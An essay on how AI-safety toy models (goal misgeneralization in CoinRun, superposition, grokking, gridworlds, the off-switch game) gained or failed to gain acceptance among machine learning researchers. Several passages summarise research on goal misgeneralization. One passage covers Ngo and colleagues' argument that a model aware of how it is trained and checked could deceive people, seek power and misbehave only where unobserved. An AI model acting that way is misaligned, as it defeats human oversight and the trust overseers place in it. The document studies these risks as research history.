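The formula requires an agent's choices to be consistent with each other. If an agent chooses A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 for each choice. Multiplying them gives odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, so the agent has to choose A nine times in ten. When Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

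The agents' preferences also depended systematically on their training history. Agents continued to value features of their first object after training on the second, and reversing the order could change the result considerably. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues had seen with the yellow line, so neither preference holds in general.

This result is the best reply to the claim that goals add nothing, because a description of the networks in terms of preferences predicted choices that the experimenters had not used to fit it. The result does not show that the networks store anything like a score for each object. The test also took place in small mazes, where the possible goals were a short list of coloured shapes.

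In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares objects to the word "misgeneralization". He contrasts an AI that cares about making people happy and ends up drugging them with one that made people happy in training only because of a balance of other desires. The second AI never had the goal that supposedly generalized badly. A commenter in a related discussion disliked the word because it suggests that there is one natural, correct way to generalize. In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the agent could not tell this from the training levels.

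### Why the experiments won acceptance

The claim accepted at ICML was more modest than the original idea. Hubinger and colleagues were worried about networks that contain an optimizer with its own objective. The ICML reviewers had to accept only that a trained agent can competently do the wrong thing after its environment changes. An experimenter can demonstrate that in a video game without knowing how the network works, so researchers accepted the idea partly because it had become easier to test.

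Success in large models cannot explain why researchers accepted the idea, because ICML published the experiments before Shah and colleagues released the Gopher example, and about four years before the experiments with position and with Alice and Bob.

The neutral name "goal misgeneralization" probably helped less than it seems, since ICML had already listed the work under "objective robustness". The published paper still has traces of that term, such as the graph label "fully objective nonrobust" for one baseline, so the authors may have changed the name late. But both names avoid the language of mesa-optimizers, and nobody tried submitting the same experiments as work on inner alignment. ICML's keywords for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* include robustness and deep reinforcement learning, both already familiar subjects at the conference, as well as safety.

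Researchers probably would not have accepted goal misgeneralization without seeing it in trained agents, because the 2019 argument already had most of the other things that might have persuaded them, including a clear toy example. But trained agents were not enough by themselves, since DeepMind's gridworlds also came with them and outsiders mostly ignored the question the gridworlds were built to study.

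CoinRun had two advantages over the gridworlds. First, it was part of Procgen, a benchmark already used by people who studied generalization, and they could see that training on 100,000 varied levels had not taught the agent to pursue the coin. Second, the result was harder to predict. Failure was close to certain in the gridworlds with a hidden score, but in CoinRun, going to the coin and going to the right both fitted the training data, and only an experiment could show which the network would learn. A reader might still have guessed the main result, but probably not that the actor would run through a wall to which the critic assigned a high value, or that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels would make so much difference. The videos probably helped too. When *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021) announced the experiments on a forum, Neel Nanda praised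 the clips and suggested putting shorter ones on YouTube.

The paper by Shah and colleagues partially tests this explanation. It used the same name and studied trained systems, including much larger models, and all its authors worked at DeepMind, but most of its tasks were new and built to show the effect. *Privacy Collapse* (January 2026) still cited it as a preprint. This is only weak evidence that using a standard benchmark matters, because Shah and colleagues may never have submitted the paper to a conference, and authors often cite preprints of published work.

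Acceptance has since spread beyond reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the coin experiment to explain how an AI system can become misaligned. In theoretical work, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a general lemma that an agent may pursue the wrong goal in new situations if its training cannot distinguish that goal from the right one. Hubinger and colleagues had made nearly the same point seven years earlier with an example about red doors.

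## How other disciplines received the superposition model

The superposition model came from Anthropic, a well-known AI company, and the model's first users were mostly interpretability researchers who already followed Anthropic's work. Physicists, mathematicians, theoretical computer scientists and neuroscientists had less reason to defer to the company, so their interest is a better check on whether the model spread on its merits.

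### Physics: the toy with thousands of features

Physicists often find a system easier to describe when it is very large, because its details average out. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) applied this approach to the superposition model in *The Persian Rug*. They made all features equally common and important, gave the network separate weights for compressing and reconstructing them, and trained networks with up to 8,192 features.

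Multiplying the two sets of weights gives a table with a row and a column for each feature. The diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature affects its own output, and the other entries are interference. As the networks grew, the diagonal entries became nearly equal, as did the biases, and the interference at each output came to resemble normally distributed noise. The strength of the signal, the bias and the size of the noise, σ, were then enough to describe the whole network.

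Training can adjust the first two freely but can reduce the noise only so far. For n features in m dimensions, each active with probability p, and a signal strength of 1,

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1).

The first factor is the variance of a single feature. The second is the smallest possible sum of a feature's squared overlaps with all the others. Evenly spread arrangements such as the pentagon reach this minimum. With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions and p = 1/100, σ is at least 0.17, while the average strength of an active feature is 0.5.

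Cowsik and colleagues then wrote by hand a set of weights that reaches this minimum and matches the loss of the trained networks. When plotted as colours, the handmade weights look like a Persian carpet, whereas the trained ones look like noise. Because their losses match, interpreting the carpet's pattern would reveal nothing about the algorithm. The shapes that Elhage and colleagues found in small networks also stop mattering in this limit.

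The solution also implies that replacing ReLU with any other function that acts on each output separately improves the loss by at most a constant factor. Sparse autoencoders decode in much the same way, so Cowsik and colleagues expect that small changes to the autoencoders' activation functions will still leave errors in how strongly each feature is active.

*The Persian Rug* assumes that the network represents every feature. Guo and colleagues, who found that narrow networks leave some features out, estimated the width at which this stops. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, but the interference from representing it falls as the network widens. If E of the n features are active on average, the two costs balance at a width of about

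E ln(n/E),

up to a constant factor. For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives 265. Well below the critical width, the loss grows in proportion to E, and well above it, roughly as E². When some features are more common than others, the network needs more width to represent them all, although its loss is lower.

Physicists have also discussed the toy model at their own meetings. Liu and colleagues presented their scaling-law result at a meeting of the American Physical Society in 2026.

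### Mathematics: compressed sensing and frames

The formula for the critical width has the same form as a classic result in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a signal from few measurements. In the mid-2000s Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others proved that about k log(n/k) suitable measurements are enough to recover a list of n numbers exactly if at most k of them are nonzero. The recovery method searches all the lists that fit the measurements for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which a single layer of a neural network cannot do.

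Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied the case where a network has to read each feature with a single linear operation. In the worst case, the interference from all k active features shifts a reading in the same direction, so each overlap has to be below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random directions for n features achieve this at a width of about k² log n/ε², and Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement does much better. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the width that compressed sensing needs, but quadruples the width that linear reading needs. In both cases, the total number of features can still grow exponentially with width.

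Garg and colleagues also corrected the 2022 paper's assumption that storing features linearly and reading them linearly are nearly the same thing. They showed that two features can be stored in almost parallel directions and still be easy to read, as long as the direction used to read each one is nearly perpendicular to the direction that stores the other.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) finds that a width proportional to k is enough if the readings are allowed to fail on rare, worst-case combinations of features.

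In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) kept the toy model's formula, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), but made the task easier to analyse. Features are either on or off, and the network only has to identify which are on. They used frame theory, which studies sets of vectors that outnumber the dimensions they occupy. In an equiangular tight frame, the vectors have length 1 and cover the space evenly, and every pair overlaps by the same, smallest possible amount.

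One such frame has 50 vectors in 25 dimensions, and each pair overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. When k features are active, an inactive feature's reading can be as high as k/7, and an active feature's can be as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7. For k = 3, these limits are 3/7 and 5/7, so a threshold between them always separates the two groups. For k = 4, both limits are 4/7, so no threshold is guaranteed to work. Yet *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* includes an example in which the same frame correctly identifies six active features, because their overlaps partly cancel.

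The general theorems have the same gap. In d dimensions, a good frame can handle every combination of up to about √d active features, but it can handle nearly all random combinations of up to about d/log n. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved that in a real equiangular tight frame with more than d + 1 vectors, every vector, with at most one exception, forms roughly as many acute as obtuse angles with the others. They expect this new result to interest frame theorists who have no interest in neural networks.

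In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) dropped the assumption that each concept has a single direction. Instead, each concept has its own curve or surface, and the network adds together points from them. Using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books, Modell found a curve for release dates in the language model Llama 2-7b. Moving the model's activations along this curve influenced the release year it gave for a work. Modell's account keeps the 2022 toy model's idea that representations add up, but little else from it.

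### Theoretical computer science: how much a network can compute

Elhage and colleagues could not say how much extra computation superposition makes possible. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) chose a task simple enough to answer this question. Given m features that are each on or off, the network must determine whether both features in every pair are on. One neuron can check one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but using a separate neuron for each pair would require 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

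Their network instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires if at least two of them are on. To check a pair of features, the network averages all the neurons connected to both. Other active features set off a few of these neurons by mistake, but averaging keeps the error small if few features are on at once. The number of neurons needed then grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, a deep network needs a width of about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, and extra layers that remove interference before it builds up. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later looked for this kind of error correction in language models.

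Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the answer for every pair of features. A probe can therefore detect a combination of features that the network never uses, which is a reason to be cautious about probing experiments.

Adler and Shavit proved that computing k features takes at least on the order of √(k log k) neurons. They did this by counting possible tasks. Suppose a network must be able to rearrange 1,000 features into any order, given the right weights. Specifying one of the 1,000! possible orders takes about 8,530 bits. If each weight holds 8 bits, the network needs at least 1,067 weights, and a square table of weights needs at least 33 rows. The argument does not depend on the activation function or on how the neurons are connected. Storing k features without computing anything can take as few as log k neurons, so computing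 takes exponentially more.

They also designed a network for pairs of features that comes close to the limit. According to Adler and Shavit, Adler and other colleagues later found one of the network's techniques in small networks trained by gradient descent.

By October 2026, theorists had worked out exact constants for a related problem. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, store m features along random directions, with k of them on, and give each pair its own unit to check whether both are on. The question is how wide the stored vector has to be, not how many units read it. A unit adds its two features' readings, which should give 0, 1 or 2, and compares the sum with a threshold. When k grows much more slowly than m, the required widths are:

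| What counts as success | Threshold at 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The expected number of wrong outputs approaches zero | 16k ln m | 4k ln m |
| The chance that every output is right approaches one | 8k ln m | 2k ln m |

The first standard is stricter because the pairs share features, so one unusually bad reading spoils many pairs at once. Such a rare event can add a lot to the average number of errors while hardly affecting the chance of a perfect result. Moving the threshold close to 2 helps because it makes errors less likely for pairs with one feature on, which vastly outnumber pairs with both on.

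### Neuroscience: comparing two networks

Neuroscientists already had their own term for what polysemantic neurons do: mixed selectivity. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, connected it to superposition and asked what this means for the standard ways of comparing two brains or networks. (The first author is Sunny Liu, not the Yizhou Liu of the scaling-law paper.)

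Representational similarity analysis compares two systems' responses to the same pictures. An experimenter measures how similar each system's responses are for every pair of pictures, then correlates the two sets of results. If the systems store features in superposition, two pictures with nothing in common can produce similar responses in one system because their features' directions happen to overlap, while different features overlap in the other.

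The researchers derived how much this lowers the score. If two systems each store the same n features in m neurons, along independent random directions, the expected score is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons it is 0.09, even though both systems represent the same features. Centered kernel alignment, another common measure, gives the same result, and linear regression gets worse in a similar way at predicting one system's activity from the other's. In simulations, two systems that shared only some of their features could score higher than two that shared all of them, if the second pair had fewer neurons.

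In simulations with enough neurons, the score returned almost to 1 when Liu, Issa and colleagues first used sparse autoencoders to recover the features. Recovered features also matched better than raw activations in pretrained vision and language models. The formula assumes that the directions are unrelated, but networks with similar designs may arrange their features in similar ways. The experiments also used artificial systems, so they point to a possible error for neuroscientists to avoid but don't establish that brains use superposition.

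### What was already known

Many of these ideas are older than the toy model. Representing a concept by a pattern across many neurons was a common idea in early neural network research. Modell credits superposition to Elhage and colleagues, but also to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1990 and to a 2013 paper on word embeddings. *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025) lists several older names for "computing in superposition", including holographic reduced representation and vector symbolic architecture. In these systems, a programmer assigns a random vector to each symbol and adds vectors to store several symbols at once. The minimum overlap in the physicists' and mathematicians' results comes from work by Robert Rankin in 1955 and Lloyd Welch in 1974.

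The closest precursor is a 2018 paper by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on words with several meanings. They found that a word's vector is approximately a sum of vectors for its senses. The vector for "tie" combines a vector related to clothing with one related to sports results. Hänni and colleagues call Arora's group the first in modern deep learning to discuss storing many features in superposition.

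The idea and most of the mathematics in "Toy Models of Superposition" came from earlier work. Elhage and colleagues contributed a small network that learns superposition by ordinary gradient descent, with features that the experimenter knows and can make rarer or more important. This let them study when superposition appears. Earlier theorists had not addressed that question because they usually assumed a set of vectors and studied what could be recovered from it.

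The superposition model also has to recover its features in one step, whereas decoders in compressed sensing can run a long search. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the simplest example, in which two features share one dimension. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, but with ReLU the unexplained share approaches zero as the features become rarer. Much of the later theory concerns what such one-step decoders can do, so the model gave specialists a new question about objects they already understood.

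### How independent the new users were

Several of these groups had ties to AI safety research or to Anthropic.

| Work | Where the authors worked | Tie to AI safety or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cowsik and colleagues | Stanford's physics department; one independent | None in their affiliations; the Simons Foundation funded one author |
| Guo and colleagues | MIT | None in their affiliations |
| Garg and colleagues | Cornell | None in their affiliations |
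| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | Four US institutions, including Ohio State and the Air Force Institute of Technology | MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, partly funded the first author |
| Modell | Imperial College London | None in the affiliation |
| Hänni and colleagues | Cadenza Labs, Caltech and Apollo Research, among others | Cadenza Labs and Apollo Research work on AI safety |
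| Adler and Shavit | MIT and the software company Red Hat | None in their affiliations |
| Li, Jiang and colleagues | New South Wales, Sydney and Cambridge | None in their affiliations |
| Liu, Issa and colleagues | Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, UC San Diego, New York University and the Flatiron Institute | One author worked at Anthropic |

The ties matter most in theoretical computer science, where people from AI safety organizations posed the problem. Adler and Shavit borrowed a task from Hänni's group, checking pairs, and credit Anthropic's papers with inspiring their approach. Their result is still good evidence of outside interest, because two researchers with no apparent stake in alignment found the problem worth solving and proved a kind of limit that its originators had not. The works are also not all independent, since *The Ball and the Box* shares three authors with the survey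 *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

Researchers in other departments can also have a stake in interpretability. Cowsik and colleagues, for example, open by arguing that people must be able to rely on AI systems that control basic functions of society, and they hope to improve sparse autoencoders. The clearest cases of researchers using the superposition model for their own discipline's purposes are the theorem about frames and the warning about comparing neural systems, and both come from papers for which the table lists a tie.

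All nine works date from 2024 or later, after sparse autoencoders had found interpretable features in language models. Both Cowsik's group and Adler and Shavit cite those features as a reason to study superposition. Zhongtian Chen and colleagues published an earlier analysis in 2023, which solved part of the toy model with two hidden dimensions and one active feature at a time, but one of them, Jake Mendel, also co-wrote the paper by Hänni and colleagues. Confirmation in larger models came too late to attract the toy model's first users. It may well have helped to attract these later ones, though the timing fits equally well with a famous paper slowly reaching other departments.

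## Evidence for community norms: venues, cost, vocabulary and reputation

Researchers tend to read and cite what other researchers already discuss, so a toy model that becomes popular can stay popular. Cost, venue, wording and the makers' reputations may have determined which toy models got early attention.

### Popular effects with little practical use

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that machine learning researchers give lasting attention to several effects that rarely matter to people who build AI systems. One is grokking; when they wrote, attempts to observe it in realistic training had failed. Another is double descent, in which a network's test error falls as the network gets more parameters, then rises, then falls again. This effect generally disappears when developers take the usual precautions against overfitting.

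Their third example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a smaller one that could learn the task equally well by itself. Engineers could save a lot of computing power if they could find the smaller network in advance, but the original method requires training the large one first. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, said in 2023 that people should no longer work on lottery tickets as a research area.

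By 5 June 2025, Google Scholar listed 7,272 citations of the three papers that introduced these effects. Jeffares and van der Schaar also searched the 2024 main-track papers at three leading conferences for the phrases "double descent", "grokking" and "lottery ticket", and found at least one of them in 149 papers at NeurIPS, 132 at ICML and 108 at ICLR. These figures show that the effects are widely known, but not how much of the interest is in grokking. The papers on the other two effects are three years older, and the search counted any paper with even a passing mention.

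The attention grokking received is odd because machine learning researchers usually say they want to be useful, and a strict norm of usefulness would have worked against it. In a 2022 study of the values stated in machine learning papers, Birhane and colleagues found that 96 per cent appealed to performance and more than half to real-world use.

Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest several reasons people study such effects anyway. The experiments run on modest computers, and standard textbooks contain most of what is needed to reproduce them. The systems are small enough for mathematicians to prove things about them and for experimenters to check the proofs. Nobody is competing for the top score on a benchmark, so a careful experiment can be interesting whatever its result.

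These reasons are plausible, but Jeffares and van der Schaar offered them as advantages of the subject and did not ask researchers why they had chosen it. The way the toy models' makers recruited others provides some support. The forum post *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* advertised for an intern and recommended the problem to newcomers because it was concrete, needed only tiny models and fitted in an online notebook. Elhage and colleagues also published a notebook that reproduces some of their figures.

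Jeffares and van der Schaar chose the three effects because they contradict what researchers expect of neural networks, so surprise could explain the effects' popularity just as well as low cost does.

### A theory of prime numbers

When experiments require few resources, it is also easy to produce explanations that fit their results. Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a theory in which prime numbers explain both grokking and double descent, to show how little a good fit can mean. They rounded each of a network's parameters to a whole number and counted the primes. Averaged over ten runs, the count closely followed test performance in both cases, even though they calculated it without using the test answers.

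The trick works because neither 0 nor 1 is prime. A weight has to reach 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the smallest prime, and the weights in the grokking network start much closer to zero. For example, if a layer's weights start between −1/√n and 1/√n, and n is 100, none is larger than 0.1. Primes appear only after the weights have grown, later in training, when test accuracy is also rising. In the double descent example, the larger networks also have more parameters to count.

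Nobody would believe this theory, but serious theories of grokking also use the quantity behind it, the size of the weights. Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that even an explanation based on weight size would necessarily be useful, because they want an explanation to predict something beyond the case it was built for. Some theories of grokking do this, at least on toy models. One led Varma and colleagues to predict ungrokking. But Jeffares and van der Schaar complain that researchers make little effort to compare their explanations with rival ones. If they are right, an explanation can be published without replacing any of the others.

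### Whether reviewers reward cheap experiments

Diaz-Rodriguez describes almost the opposite incentive, a "complexity premium" that leads reviewers to undervalue small experiments that isolate a mechanism. Large laboratories can meet reviewers' expectations by having some people run big experiments and others derive theorems, but small groups cannot.

Both accounts could be right, because they concern different decisions. A researcher with one graphics processor may choose to study grokking because it needs little computing power, and a reviewer may then mark the paper down because the network is small. Neither account has data on how reviewers treat small experiments. If Diaz-Rodriguez is right, though, the popular toy models succeeded even though reviewers held their low computing requirements against them, and those requirements helped only by attracting people to work on the models.

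### Two founding papers outside the conferences

The two popular toy models became influential without being published at a leading conference, and publication at one did not ensure that a model was widely taken up. Anthropic put the superposition paper on its own website in September 2022. OpenAI's grokking paper circulated as a preprint, and Jeffares and van der Schaar still cited it as one three years later. The off-switch game appeared at IJCAI and the power-seeking theorems at NeurIPS, but neither was taken up as widely.

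Elhage and colleagues printed signed comments from outside researchers in place of anonymous reviews, following an experiment by the online journal *Distill*. The comments are unusually direct evidence of what early readers liked. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI thought the work was plausibly very important for training more interpretable models, and also "very simple and elegant". Tom McGrath of DeepMind thought superposition might be central to interpretability research. But these readers had no power to reject the paper, and people who comment under their own names at the authors' invitation are likely to be polite.

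Most of the commentators worked on AI safety. Wu and Mossing belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, and others came from Redwood Research, Conjecture and the Future of Humanity Institute. Evan Hubinger of MIRI, who also commented, was the first author of the 2019 paper on inner alignment. The superposition model's first audience therefore overlapped with the audience for the toy models that outsiders neglected. Other machine learning researchers' hostility to alignment research cannot explain why these readers took up the model so quickly.

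### From a forum post to ICLR

Neel Nanda began the work explaining how a small transformer adds numbers as an independent research project and described it in a forum post. Nanda reports that arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post most of their preprints, rejected the resulting paper twice. It appeared there on 12 January 2023. That year ICLR ranked it in the top 25 per cent of its papers, and Nanda and colleagues gave an oral presentation. The rejections are weak evidence of what the field thought, because arXiv's moderators judge whether a submission suits the server and do not review its results as a conference does.

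The move to a conference changed the presentation. The forum post ended with thoughts on what the results meant for alignment, while the conference abstract mentions neither alignment nor AI safety. Some of what Nanda considered the more interesting speculation went into an appendix. But ICLR already had a subject area that explicitly included AI safety and interpretability, and Nanda and colleagues submitted the paper there.

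ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, and the authors had to certify that no link in the paper would reveal who they were. This limits the influence of reputation but does not remove it, since a reviewer who had read the forum post would have recognized the work. One co-author was Jacob Steinhardt. In the survey by Gates and Burns, machine learning researchers had preferred his writing about AI safety.

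Nanda later estimated that submitting the work to ICLR probably accounted for less than half of its success in drawing people into interpretability, and that going viral on Twitter did much more to make people aware of it. Peer review made the work seem more legitimate and easier to cite. It also made the writing, ideas and experiments "much better and clearer", and Nanda gave most of the credit for that to a co-author, Lawrence Chan. The ICLR version was therefore both better and more conventional, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered.

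Some readers also valued the work for reasons Nanda rejected. One commenter called it some of the most significant alignment research in recent years, and Nanda replied that it did not belong in that category. In the later assessment, Nanda thought people were too interested in the addition algorithm and in grokking, and that the main achievement was showing that researchers could fully work out an unexpected algorithm inside a trained network.

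### Alignment arguments in the language of deep learning

Some alignment researchers have changed their vocabulary to reach a wider audience. Dan Hendrycks and several co-authors wrote a paper for machine learning researchers on open safety problems, and Hendrycks explained their choices in the *Alignment Newsletter*. They avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which means AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. Hendrycks called research exclusively about AGI "a nonstarter" for most academics. The paper either hinted at threats to human survival or called them "permanent catastrophe".

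Hendrycks hoped that interesting problems would attract researchers and that safety work would earn prestige. He did not expect alignment philosophy to win them over. The paper covered more than reinforcement learning because most machine learning researchers work on subjects such as text and images and do not use the equations of reinforcement learning. If so, DeepMind's gridworlds used a formalism familiar to only part of the field. Hendrycks also thought that many safety problems were easier to study outside gridworlds.

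This is good evidence that an experienced author expected wording to matter. It does not show that the expectation was correct, and the acceptance of a later paper casts doubt on part of it. ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) as a position paper, even though it used "AGI" throughout, including in the abstract, and argued that such systems might learn to deceive people and seek power.

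Ngo and colleagues complain that most earlier writing on the subject used abstract concepts from older kinds of AI, and that the writing about deep learning, including an earlier work by Ngo, was informal and engaged little with the research literature. In response, they restate the arguments in terms of how developers train language models, first to predict text and then with rewards based on human feedback.

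For example, they ask whether a network represents possible outcomes and which plans would lead to them, and whether it consistently uses both to choose actions that favour some of those outcomes. They call this planning towards internally represented goals, and their definition does not rely on the idea of a mesa-optimizer that conducts an explicit search. They cite experiments on game-playing networks as early evidence for parts of such planning.

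They also use the keys-and-chests experiment to introduce goal misgeneralization, then explain why it might get worse as AI improves. Suppose an agent plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that estimates the reward those results will bring. Better predictions make the agent less likely to fail through incompetence, but if its reward estimates are wrong, they also help it reach the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues had worried about similar failures, but this argument relies on two familiar parts of a reinforcement learning system.

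The paper presents a little new evidence, from a test in which a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 per cent of questions about its own design and training. It uses this result to support the argument that a model which knows how people train and check it could misbehave only where it expects them not to notice. But the paper describes its contribution as mainly conceptual analysis, which it calls typical of position papers at ICLR.

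They still felt obliged to defend arguing about things nobody had clearly observed or formalized. They gave three reasons: researchers cannot verify how present networks work and so must rely partly on informal analysis, new abilities can appear with little warning, and AI is improving quickly enough that waiting could be dangerous. Including this defence suggests that they expected reviewers to object to speculation.

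The effect of the paper's wording is hard to isolate. Ngo (2022) posted the first version as sole author in August 2022, in blunter language than the abstract ICLR accepted, and the paper had been revised five times by March 2024. During that time OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers published more evidence of goal misgeneralization and of models exploiting their rewards. Reviewers in late 2023 therefore had more reason to take the argument seriously, regardless of its wording.

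Skill in academic writing may also have helped. Nanda credits Lawrence Chan, the second author, with almost all the work of fitting the grokking paper to academic conventions. Two papers are too few to show that this made the difference.

ICLR listed *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* as a poster. As with the power-seeking theorems, reviewers could accept the paper without agreeing with its conclusion. They also didn't have to accept a toy model, because the paper replaces idealized agents with a description of how developers train AI. The paper is better evidence that conceptual arguments can get into a machine learning conference than that the older toy models would have got in if they had been worded differently.

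### Two communities that studied language models

In interpretability research, two groups used similar methods on similar networks but attracted different amounts of attention. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces one group to natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI concerned with human language. From about 2016 these researchers examined how networks represent grammar and which neurons or layers are responsible. By 2018 they had their own workshop, and in 2020 the main NLP conference gave the subject its own track.

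The second group formed around the work of Chris Olah, a co-author of the superposition paper. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image classifiers, to distinguish it from the popular method of highlighting the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In 2021 Olah and colleagues turned to language models, where NLP researchers were already pursuing much the same aims. Many who followed came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning, because they believed understanding language models could reduce a threat to human survival.

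Until the middle of 2023, this second group shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some alignment researchers opposed publishing it because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know the group existed. Once its members began to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the group was ignoring years of earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked in 2023 that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

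NLP researchers had published on sparse representations since at least 2018, but Anthropic's 2023 results with sparse autoencoders set off a rush of follow-up papers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe material incentives. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, had given millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Students who needed advisers were excited about the subject, and funders needed researchers to support. NLP researchers increasingly called their own work mechanistic interpretability, even when their methods had not changed.

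The word "mechanistic" acquired four meanings in interpretability research. Two are technical. The strict one covers research that finds the causal steps between a network's input and output, and the looser one covers any research that looks inside a network. The other two are social. One covers work by members of the newer mechanistic interpretability community, and the other covers all interpretability research. Because the word can identify an author's social circle instead of a method, it is reasonable to suspect that the social circle affects who reads the work.

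This is probably the best evidence for the norms explanation, since much of the method stayed the same while the label and the community changed. But Saphra and Wiegreffe have published in the older tradition, and they rely partly on social media posts for the complaints. They also credit the newer group with real advances, so some of the extra attention may have been deserved. One advance was the discovery of induction heads, pairs of components in a transformer that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Earlier researchers had mostly described such components one at a time.

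Mechanistic interpretability spread among machine learning researchers even though it, too, appeared on forums and came from people worried about human extinction. This counts against a simpler version of the explanation, that researchers ignored conceptual alignment work for those two reasons. Jeffares and van der Schaar's ICML paper even cites a forum post by Quintin Pope for the criticism that very simple tasks may give a misleading picture of grokking.

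### Prestige and cost across the cases

The following five cases suggest that neither a laboratory's prestige nor low running costs are enough to make a toy model popular, since these models fared differently from others with the same advantages.

| Toy model | Makers' employers | Where it appeared | What someone needs to study it | Uptake outside alignment research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition model | Mainly Anthropic | Company website | A small computer | Wide |
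| Grokking transformer | OpenAI | Preprint | A small computer | Wide |
| AI Safety Gridworlds | DeepMind | Preprint | A small computer | Limited, mostly as a benchmark |
| Off-switch game | University of California, Berkeley | IJCAI | Pen and paper | Limited |
| Power-seeking theorems | Three US universities | NeurIPS | Pen and paper | Unclear, probably limited |

A well-known employer probably helps a paper find its first readers, but it does not ensure that they will build on it. DeepMind was at least as famous in 2017 as Anthropic was in 2022, yet few outsiders followed it in studying misspecified goals in gridworlds. Nanda's project reached ICLR without needing a laboratory's name, although it benefited from studying grokking, an effect that OpenAI had already made famous.

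Compute requirements distinguish the cases even less well, because all five need little compute. The off-switch game needs the least, since a reader can work out its main result by hand. The effort needed to find something new differed more. Outsiders found new results in the superposition model almost at once. Researchers who took up grokking could vary the data, the weight decay or the network and see what happened. Adding to the off-switch game required proving a new theorem, and making progress on the gridworlds required inventing a general method of avoiding harm that the reward does not penalize.

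This version of the cost explanation fits the cases better, but it is no longer purely about norms. Researchers can get new results from a toy model on a small computer only if the model still contains something that its makers have not found, which is close to the surprise explanation.
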